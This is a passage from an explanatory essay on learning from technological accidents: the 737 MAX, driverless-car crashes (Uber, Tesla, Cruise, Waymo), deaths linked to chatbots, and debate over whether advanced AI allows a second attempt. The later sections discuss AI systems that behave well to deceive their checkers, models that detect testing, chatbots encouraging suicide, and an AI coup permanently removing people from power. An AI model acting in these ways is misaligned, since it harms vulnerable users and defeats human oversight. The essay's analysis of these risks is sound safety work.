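That figure depended on the assumption that 99 in 100 crews would cope with the fault. By December 2018, two crews had faced it. One coped with the help of a third pilot, and the other crashed. If the assumption were right, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts would have been about 2%. The FAA's analysts therefore had good reason to doubt the assumption before they used it.

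On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX soon after take-off from Addis Ababa. The pilots knew about the earlier crash and cut the power to the tail motor as the FAA had advised, but the aircraft was going so fast that they couldn't turn the tail back with the hand wheel. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. The two crashes killed 346 people in total.

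China grounded the MAX the next day, and the United States grounded it on 13 March for 20 months. MCAS now compares both sensors and shuts down if they disagree, acts only once each time the angle rises, and cannot overpower a pilot pulling on the control column. Pilots must train for it in a simulator. A December 2020 law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS and requires the FAA to review how manufacturers assume pilots will react. It also gives the FAA more control over company employees who do safety checks on its behalf.

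### Commercial pressure

Boeing wanted pilots to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the training was needed. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to treat MCAS as a minor addition that pilots could handle with their existing skills. The assumption that they could handle it also supported the choice of one sensor, the hazard rating and the short manual. If that assumption was wrong, so were all three, which makes it a common cause in the sense used for emergency pumps.

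The FAA was supposed to catch this, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, and some key FAA staff did not know how powerful MCAS had become. Aviation's excellent record may have made the delegation seem reasonable. But that record was weak evidence about the safety of a new system that had hardly flown, just as NASA's 24 safe shuttle flights had been weak evidence about the safety of the next launch.

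Investigators recovered the data recorder from the first crash within days, and Boeing had a good idea of the cause within about a week. The information needed to ground the fleet was available four months before the second crash. But no rule required aircraft with an unexplained or uncorrected danger of this kind to stay on the ground until someone showed they were safe, whatever the cost to the manufacturer.

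The pressure continued after the new law. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back four bolts. Nobody died. This time the FAA grounded the affected aircraft within a day, then capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 a month until October 2025.

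## Driverless cars and chatbots, 2016 to 2026

Investigators of the Therac-25 could find the mistakes in its program by reading it. Nobody can write a program that describes what a pedestrian looks like from every angle and in every light, so engineers who build driverless cars train a model on huge numbers of labelled images, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels.

This leaves the engineers without a specification to check the finished model against. A mathematical proof that the car always recognises pedestrians would need an exact definition of a pedestrian, which the engineers could not write. Reading the model does not help much, since it consists of millions of numbers. They can still test it, but a model that does well on scenes like those in its training data may fail on a kind of scene that was rare in that data. Retraining it to correct one error can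 also change its answers elsewhere, so the old test results no longer fully apply.

### Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo, hit her at 39 mph. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

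| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
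| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The radar first detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away. The car needed only about 70 feet to stop once the brakes took hold, based on the police estimate of how hard it could brake on that road. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it ignored her earlier positions, so it never determined that she was walking across the road. Its designers had also not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

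The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but she got no signal that it had begun. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely. Hard braking could not prevent this one, so with 0.2 seconds left the car sounded an alarm and began to slow down gently.

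The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off in self-driving mode, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system would probably have done somewhat worse.

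That left the operator as the only safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. She had already supervised the car on that route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Bainbridge had warned that people are bad at such monotonous watching.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety practice as a contributing factor. It would be fairer to put the company first, because it made one person the last safeguard while knowing that operators looked at their phones, and it could have expected this accident. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier to run more cars. In less than a year it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, even though it rarely checked the videos unless someone had reported a problem. It had no dedicated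 safety manager and no formal safety plan.

Most of Uber's later changes worked whether or not the operator was paying attention. The software now kept its record of an object when the classification changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked hard even when that could only make a collision less severe. Engineers also changed the frequency of Uber's radars, which let Volvo's system stay on. In Uber's simulation, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact.

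The unstable classifications are a typical weakness of learned perception, but people had written the rules that made them deadly. An analyst could have found the problem before the crash by asking when "do not brake" would be an unsafe command.

The board also wanted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, to require companies to submit a safety assessment before testing such cars on public roads. NHTSA (2020) replied the following March, but the assessments stayed voluntary.

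### Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. In May 2016 Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, drove under the side of a lorry crossing the highway. The NTSB recommended that carmakers stop such systems from working on roads they were not designed for. Tesla did not adopt the limit, and in March 2019 another driver in Florida, Jeremy Banner, died in almost the same way.

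NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024 after examining 956 crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse of the system had apparently played a part. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, about as long as Herzberg had been visible. Tesla had recalled two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings to drivers, but crashes continued, and NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked.

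Other counts are higher. *Robots Are Already Killing People* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023) reported that Autopilot had been implicated in more than 40 deaths. Being implicated is a looser test than NHTSA's, since a car can be on Autopilot in a crash that no driver or computer could have avoided. None of these counts shows whether Autopilot is more or less dangerous than a person driving alone, because that comparison requires the number of miles driven with and without Autopilot on comparable roads.

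The regulator is also investigating Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, which also needs a watchful driver despite its name. The regulator opened one investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in fog, glare or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. It opened another in October 2025, covering about 2.9 million cars, after 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights.

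In 2023, two California juries cleared Tesla of blame for crashes. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the company one-third responsible for the death of Naibel Benavides Leon, whom a Tesla hit in 2019 while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. The driver had his foot on the accelerator, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including punitive damages. A verdict on one crash is little evidence of how safe the system is on average, but it gives carmakers a reason to design for inattentive drivers, as the compensation laws of the 1910s gave factory owners a reason to guard their machines.

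### What Cruise told the regulators

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a minor crash. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

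Cruise employees met state and federal officials the next day. They knew about the dragging but did not mention it, and relied on a video to show it. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate said a poor internet connection interrupted the video in some meetings. The firm found bad judgement and hostility towards regulators but no proof of a plan to deceive them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which said it had not seen the dragging at its meeting, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

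Cruise had also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA. In 2024 it agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty, then paid another $500,000 after admitting to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had warned that one crash by an immature system might turn the public against the whole industry. The Cruise crash ended only that company's service, and the concealment probably did more damage than the collision.

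The engineering fault was easy to fix, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software. But outsiders can learn from an accident only if the company that holds the recordings is honest about them.

### How many miles are enough?

Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without killing anyone to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse:

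n = ln(1 − 0.95) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

The 3/n rule for testing software gives the same answer. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the required miles. If the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Google's test cars had covered 1.3 million miles by then, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before selling them.

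Google's project became Waymo, which now carries paying passengers. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and at millions of miles a week, it must have passed 275 million soon afterwards. But the 275 million miles have to be free of deaths, including those that other drivers cause, because the figure for human drivers includes them.

In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car, NBC Bay Area reported. Nobody blamed the Waymo. In August 2026, another Waymo was involved in a fatal crash in Dallas. An early account, *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026), cleared the car.

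The table shows how far each death moves the target.

| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | Highest rate the record allows, per 100 million miles | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

At the national rate for human drivers, that distance would produce about three deaths on average. Even if the San Francisco death was the only one, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one in five chance of one death or none. Waymo itself says it has driven too few miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths.

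The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, about three instead of 58. Allowing for chance, the true reduction is very likely above 85%. There were 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

These figures come from Waymo itself, though outsiders can check much of the work. The law requires Waymo to report its crashes to NHTSA, and its researchers published their method and results for the first 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed journal. However, only Waymo supplies the mileage data. The comparison also omits motorways, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Comparing new cars with human-driven cars of all ages may explain part of Waymo's advantage, but probably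 not much of it. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, provided a more independent check. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) used crash reports from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer with injuries. Its rate in Austin was 4% higher, but Collision Repair Mag notes that the researchers had only about 555,000 miles of driving there, in which human drivers would have had roughly two crashes. The study had to use Waymo's own mileage figures. Other companies publish none, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

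A car that avoids 95% of serious crashes probably also avoids many fatal ones. A crash that breaks a pedestrian's leg and one that kills her are often the same kind of event at different speeds, unlike a slip and an explosion at a refinery. The inference is weaker for rare failures that have not happened yet.

The mileage argument also requires that the system and its use not change, according to Lorenzo Strigini, who studies how much testing can prove and is quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). But Waymo pools the miles of many software versions and keeps entering new cities. Counting only the latest version's miles would be more rigorous but would leave very few. Aircraft makers have a milder form of this problem because they change their designs much less often.

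### A survey of deaths linked to AI

Cars also dominate the wider record of fatal AI incidents. In *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three public databases of AI incidents in April 2025 for words such as "death", "kill" and "suicide". He sorted the fatal and nearly fatal cases into five categories.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Robots | Driverless and partly automated cars, weapons, factory and surgical robots |
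| Essential services | Police gunfire detection, ranking patients for liver transplants |
| Hazardous guidance | Navigation directions that led to deaths |
| Algorithmic recommendations | Social media posts that allegedly encouraged self-harm |
| Conversational agents | Chatbots that encouraged violence or suicide |

Robots accounted for more than 50 incidents, by far the largest group. Well over 30 of those were fatal accidents with self-driving or partly self-driving vehicles, most of them Teslas. Tuovinen warns against drawing strong conclusions from these counts, because it was often unclear whether Autopilot was on, Teslas are common, and many of the robots ran on ordinary programs or were remotely controlled by a person.

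He sorted the cases alone and calls the results tentative. The databases also depend largely on news reports. When a car kills someone, the death is visible and journalists want to know who was driving. If an algorithm wrongly moves a patient down a transplant list and the patient dies of liver disease, perhaps nobody asks about the algorithm. The survey therefore shows the deaths that people have connected with AI, and these may differ a lot from the deaths AI has caused.

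### Chatbots

Tuovinen found two suicides that people had linked to chatbots by April 2025, and more families have sued since. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died in February 2024. She alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had drawn him into an intense emotional relationship and failed to get him help. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Both companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot caused his death.

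The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits against the company followed in November. In December the heirs of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions.

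The deaths and many of the conversations are documented. The claim that the person would have lived without the chatbot is an allegation, and statistics cannot easily settle it. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. At the world's average suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 people a year, roughly 70,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. If ChatGPT raised or lowered that risk by 1%, there would be about 700 more or fewer deaths a year, a difference that would not stand out in the totals.

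Companies can act before that question is settled. A chatbot that encourages a person in danger is a hazard whether or not harm follows, and companies can count such conversations and try to reduce them. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards work less reliably in long conversations than in short ones. These failures, like those of driverless cars, occur in unfamiliar conditions, and they matter most for lonely people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

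### Which of these harms people can learn from

Ordinary learning from accidents is well suited to road crashes, because each crash harms few people, the cars record it in detail, and a company can send a correction to its whole fleet. The corrections don't always work at once. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that officials in Austin documented 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing school buses in the autumn of 2025. Waymo changed its software, but the district kept reporting violations, and the NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026, before any of these cars had killed a child. The same month, NHTSA (2026) began an inquiry after a Waymo hit and injured a child near a school.

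Deaths involving chatbots are harder to learn from because the cause is difficult to establish and companies replace their models within months. But after a model fails, people can still study the conversations and change the next one.

Shared software could also make many cars fail at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker, and they sent so many requests at once that waiting cars blocked junctions. This was a common-cause failure, and a fairly mild one because the cars could stop. A faulty update or an intruder that made thousands of cars accelerate at the same moment would be much closer to Machine B, and the record of separate crashes over hundreds of millions of miles gives almost no evidence of how likely that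 is.

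## The argument that AI may allow no second attempt, 2002 to 2026

If thousands of driverless cars accelerated at once, they might kill a great many people, but the survivors could still take the cars off the road and correct the software. Several writers have argued since 2002 that the failure of a much more capable AI might leave nobody able to correct anything. They usually have in mind a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. Nobody has built one, so they reason from weaker systems and from other technologies. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

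1. Some failures of advanced AI would be irrecoverable.
2. Safety that people demonstrate on weaker systems may not hold for stronger ones.
3. No safeguard is perfect.
4. A society that relies on correcting failures afterwards will therefore, sooner or later, have one it cannot correct.

Few critics dispute the third premise. They mostly attack the first two, or ask how much later "later" might be.

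### From Bostrom to Yudkowsky and Soares

In the paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car, for example, is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. He called a danger existential only if it is both global and terminal, meaning it would wipe out intelligent life on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential.

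By that standard, Chernobyl, AIDS and both world wars were endurable. People learned to handle such disasters by trial and error, but Bostrom thought this would not work for existential disasters because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors." People would have to foresee new dangers and pay to prevent them. He expected them to find this hard because they had never seen an existential disaster.

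In one of his examples, someone asks a badly programmed superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. As with the Mars Polar Lander, the failure comes from wrong instructions rather than a broken part.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, developed the second premise in a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). In a draft, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. The chapter includes a story about an image program that seemed to recognise tanks but had learned to distinguish the photographs' backgrounds. The story may be a legend, but engineers who train driverless cars face the same problem.

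Yudkowsky's best-known version of the argument is *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can do most kinds of mental work about as well as people. He uses "first critical try" to mean the first use of a system that could kill everyone if its goals were wrong. People can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but they cannot learn from a failure on that try.

Yudkowsky does not say that the problem is impossible. He thinks that if researchers could go back four years in time after every failure, they would find out within a century which ideas worked. He also thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. They have no such textbook and cannot go back, and he expects them to have little time. He guesses that five more developers will be able to destroy the world within two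 years of the first.

His standard of safety is also much lower than people often assume. He would accept a powerful system that had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

He gives several reasons why good behaviour in a weak system may not carry over to a strong one:

- Developers can't train a system by letting it kill people and then correcting it. They have to train it in safe conditions and hope that what it learns still holds in dangerous ones.
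- A more intelligent system has more options, so some faults may appear only then, or return after an early fix.
- A system might learn to behave well in order to deceive the people checking it. If this problem turned up about halfway through the order in which problems appear, half of the problems would first appear after people could no longer trust what they saw.

The Therac machines are a modest precedent for the second reason, because a software error that did no harm in one model killed patients in the next.

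In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They see the main difficulty as the gap between "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone and people can study it safely, and "after", when it is strong enough. They compare the task to building space probes, which engineers cannot reach after launch; nuclear reactors, which can run out of control faster than operators can react; and secure computer systems, which attackers search for the one case the designers missed. They argue that superintelligence would combine all three difficulties.

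Space probes also show that people can get a machine right even when they cannot repair it. Since losing the Polar Lander, NASA has landed spacecraft on Mars, partly by studying the ones it lost. Yudkowsky and Soares say people will not be able to learn from a catastrophic AI failure in this way.

### Yampolskiy's list of failures

Roman Yampolskiy tried to support the argument with evidence from past accidents. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, listed 16 failures of AI systems. (The second author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is apparently a joke.)

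| Period | Failures listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1959–2009 | 3 | Soviet computers falsely report a nuclear attack (1983) |
| 2010–2014 | 3 | A phone assistant, told "call me an ambulance", starts calling its user Ambulance |
| 2015 | 4 | A factory robot in Germany kills a worker |
| 2016 | 6 | A Tesla driver dies; a champion Go program loses a game |

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker see an exponential trend and predict that failures will become more frequent and more serious as AI becomes more capable. They also argue that, in general, an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X. For example, software that writes jokes will sometimes not be funny, and a Mars rover will fall into a crater. A general AI would do everything specialised systems do, so it would fail in all the same ways and in some new ones, possibly including one that threatens humanity.

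The list is weak evidence for the trend. Ten of the 16 failures date from the two years before publication, and Yampolskiy collected examples from his Facebook and Twitter contacts, who would have remembered recent news best. The list also gives only the first case of each kind of failure and does not adjust for the number of AI systems in use. Explosions on American steamboats became more common even as each journey became safer.

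The list also does not show that failures became more serious. The most dangerous event on it is probably the false nuclear alarm, which is the third oldest, and one of the latest is a loss at a board game. The prediction may still be right for a separate reason, which is that people give more capable systems more important jobs.

The step from "it will fail" to "it will fail catastrophically" is harder to accept, since an AI that writes jokes fails by telling a bad one. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker answer this objection by treating the safety of a superintelligence as all or nothing. A stolen password usually does limited damage, and the victim can choose a better one, but they say a superintelligence would give us only one chance, so no attack on its safeguards can be allowed to succeed. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, makes the same contrast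 between AI safety and computer security.

But even a very capable AI could fail in ordinary ways, such as by giving one patient bad advice. A failure is irrecoverable only if the system can do enormous damage and people can't stop it in time. Yampolskiy later came closer to saying this in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He allows that people may get several attempts at the easier problems of controlling AI, but only one at the worst case, a superintelligence that improves itself. He still thinks this case has no complete solution, whereas Yudkowsky thinks it has one that people probably won't find in time.

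### How soon is "eventually"?

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker propose a "Fundamental Theorem of Security", which says that every security system will eventually fail. They add, "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." No record could refute this claim or Perrow's. The theorem is also less alarming than it sounds, because a system that fails after a billion years is safe enough for most purposes.

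Suppose the chance of an irrecoverable AI failure is 1% every year. The chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of failure is about 63%. If the risk changes from year to year, the chance of avoiding failure is the product of the chances for each year. The table starts with a 1% risk in the first year and compares different rates of improvement. The 1% is illustrative, since nobody knows the real figure.

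| What happens to the yearly risk | Chance of catastrophe in 100 years | Chance if the pattern continues for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 63% | 100% |
| Falls by a fiftieth each year | 35% | 39% |
| Falls by a tenth each year | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Halves each year | 2% | 2% |
| Is 1% divided by the number of the year | 5% | 100% |

So the conclusion does not follow from the third premise alone. Imperfect safeguards make catastrophe certain only if the yearly risks add up without limit. If the risks fall fast enough, they add up to a finite total, and the catastrophe may well never happen even though no year is perfectly safe. In the last row, catastrophe is certain eventually, but the chance of it reaches 50% only after about 7 × 10^29 years, far longer than the age of the universe.

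The total risk therefore depends on whether the annual risk falls and how fast. If a 1% annual risk of AI catastrophe halved every ten years, as the risk of dying on an airline flight roughly did, the total would be about 14%. Airlines became safer partly by investigating crashes, but nobody could investigate an irrecoverable AI failure. The annual risk might also rise for a time as companies build more capable systems and run more copies of them.

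The arithmetic is less reassuring for Yudkowsky's version of the argument, which concerns the first attempt more than the long run. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% in the first year and halves each year after that, the total risk is still about 35%. More than half of that comes from the first year, before later improvements can help.

A constant yearly risk would have to be no more than about 1 in 10,000 to keep the total risk over a century below 1%. Showing this from experience, with 95% confidence, would take 30,000 years without a failure, so anyone who claims the risk is that low must have a reason other than experience.

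### Can people learn enough beforehand?

OpenAI gave one reply in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023). It said it would release less powerful versions of the technology first and learn from them, to avoid having "one shot to get it right". Faults would appear while they were still small, and governments and the public would have time to adapt. OpenAI added that it might change this policy if releasing its systems became too dangerous.

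Gradual release works well for faults that are visible and do limited harm. Even when AI agents broke into real companies' systems in 2026, people could investigate and respond. But gradual release would not reveal a fault that appears only above a certain level of ability, or one that a system has learned to hide. Releasing AI in stages also does not necessarily make the release gradual. If each version is much more capable than the last, people may not have finished studying one before the next arrives.

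Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied in more detail in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but denies that they can learn nothing useful before then, and accuses Yudkowsky of often confusing the two claims. He says researchers can build small models of the ways alignment might fail, try to understand what happens inside AI systems, and see which methods work.

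*AGI Ruin* acknowledges that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, so Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree mainly about how much of it would still apply to stronger ones. Yudkowsky expects a drastic change between weak and strong systems. Christiano thinks the change need not be drastic, because developers could keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. He also thinks that before any AI could easily overpower humanity, slightly weaker ones would have done something alarming or greatly sped up research, including safety research.

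Gradual growth in AI capabilities would not fully settle the dispute, because a gradual change can create a sudden danger. A toddler grows a little each month, and one day she can reach the stove. Parents who measure her can move the pans in time, but only if they know that height matters and that the stove is hot. Christiano's reply is therefore strongest for dangers that researchers already know to look for.

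Deliberate deception is one of those. Christiano argues that researchers can study it in advance and that, if they solve it, they can then study the problems it would have hidden. This weakens Yudkowsky's calculation that half the problems would stay hidden. But it relies heavily on solving one problem, and the deception that researchers produce in a laboratory may differ from the kind that could cause a catastrophe. Some current models can already detect when people are testing them, which gives researchers a real example to study but makes the models' test results harder to trust.

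Christiano is not very optimistic himself. He thinks there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup that permanently removes people from power. People usually solve technical problems because failures force them to, but companies can probably sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing would make them solve it until it was too late. He concludes that having only one critical try makes the problem much harder for institutions and only somewhat harder for science.

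The history of accidents supports this distinction. Before both Three Mile Island and Challenger, engineers warned their companies of the danger, and the companies failed to act.

### One blow, many steps or slow decline

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that one failure could do so much damage. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish an AI's capability from its power to affect the world, which people have to give it. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and to require a system to work reliably in less important jobs first. A failure would also have to get past defences outside the AI to cause harm. For example, if a model writes a fraudulent email, a spam filter can still block it or a bank can refuse the payment.

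If a catastrophe needs six independent steps and each has an even chance of succeeding, all six succeed only 1 time in 64. This is a good reason to doubt any scenario in which an AI needs a long run of luck.

But a system that fails once may be able to try again in another way, or other systems may try. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 79%. The steps also may not be independent, since an AI that can deceive the people guarding one step may also deceive those guarding the next.

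Yudkowsky would object more strongly to the idea that a system can earn trust by doing minor jobs well, since he thinks a deceptive AI would do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply therefore depends on defences that work whether or not the AI is honest, and on people keeping those defences in place when competitors are moving faster. Factory workers and car companies have often removed safeguards under much less pressure.

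The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether there has to be a single critical moment. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), she contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with an accumulative one, in which manipulation, computer attacks, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken a society. A shock that the society could once have absorbed then causes an irreversible collapse.

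In 2002, Bostrom had already distinguished sudden extinction, which he called a "bang", from "whimpers", in which what people value disappears gradually and irrevocably. If harm accumulates, as in Kasirzadeh's version, people get many chances to notice and correct it, so monitoring and repair are much more useful than they would be against a single sudden disaster.

However, people may not know when they have passed the point of no return. The last harm before a collapse might look no worse than earlier ones, just as the foam that destroyed Columbia looked like foam that had come off safely on earlier flights. Kasirzadeh's account therefore weakens the idea of a first critical try more than it weakens the claim that some failures are irrecoverable.

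### Tiny probabilities and flawed arguments

Someone might answer the whole argument by calculating that the risk is negligible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such a calculation may be worth little. An expert's figure is really the probability of disaster if the expert's argument is sound. The theory behind it may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or someone may have made a mistake in the sums. The full probability is:

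P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Ord and colleagues' test case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^-40, but notes that physicists have not published a figure.

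Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the argument for the collider's safety contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is 1 in a million. The second part of the formula then gives 1 in 10 billion, which is 10^30 times Mangano's figure. Making the original estimate smaller would barely reduce the total risk, because nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

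The collider could still have been safe, since a flawed argument for safety can have a true conclusion, and both numbers in the example are guesses. The remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. Bostrom mentions one for accelerators in general, which is that cosmic rays collide with far more energy than the accelerators of his time could produce. If each of two arguments had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in 100 million, provided they did not share a mistake. Knight and Leveson's students showed how easily people working separately can make the same mistake.

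The safety analysis of the Therac-25 is a real example of the problem. The analysts left out programming errors, and the chance that this omission mattered was far larger than the tiny probabilities they calculated.

The formula also applies to confident predictions of disaster. Suppose an argument puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, but has a 20% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is only 10%. The overall risk is then about 81%. The possibility of error changes a high estimate far less than it changes a tiny one.

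The opposite objection is that worrying about tiny risks would forbid almost everything, since anyone could demand a halt to an experiment by imagining a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that this problem does not arise for AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. It also compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had to advise for or against a launch without large statistical trials.

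That answers the Pascal's mugging objection, but it doesn't show that the claimed probabilities are right. They are mostly judgements by people who disagree widely. A decision-maker can reasonably take the risk seriously without accepting any particular number.

### Would a smaller disaster be a warning?

Many people hope that a limited AI disaster will come first and frighten governments into acting. This hope has good precedents, since the Armagh, TWA and Thule crashes each led to a major safety measure within a year.

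In each case people already knew of a remedy, and the accident created pressure to use it. A warning about AI would be much less useful if nobody knew how to make the systems safe. It might still lead governments to stop or slow development, as the Thule crash led the Americans to stop their airborne alert flights.

Christiano says there may be no "fire alarm", an event that convinces nearly everyone of the danger before it is severe. Even if everyone agreed that the danger was real, he thinks there is a good chance that the world would respond unproductively. In 2019 he gave humanity even odds of rising to such a challenge, and the Covid pandemic lowered his confidence.

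People might also draw the wrong lesson from a smaller disaster. If an AI agent shut down a city's electricity and engineers restored it the next day, some people would conclude that AI is dangerous and others that engineers can handle it. NASA drew the second kind of conclusion each time a shuttle returned with damaged O-rings. And a disaster caused by a criminal using AI might lead to better controls on users without reducing the danger of a system that deceives its makers.

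Yampolskiy argues against deliberately causing a small disaster as a warning, which someone who believed strongly in warnings might be tempted to do. One reason comes from his paper with Spellchecker, which argues of malicious AI in general that a system made dangerous on purpose is the hardest kind to defend against, because it may also have all the ordinary design faults. The person who released it would be relying on being able to limit the damage, which people may be unable to do if the argument for no second attempt is right.

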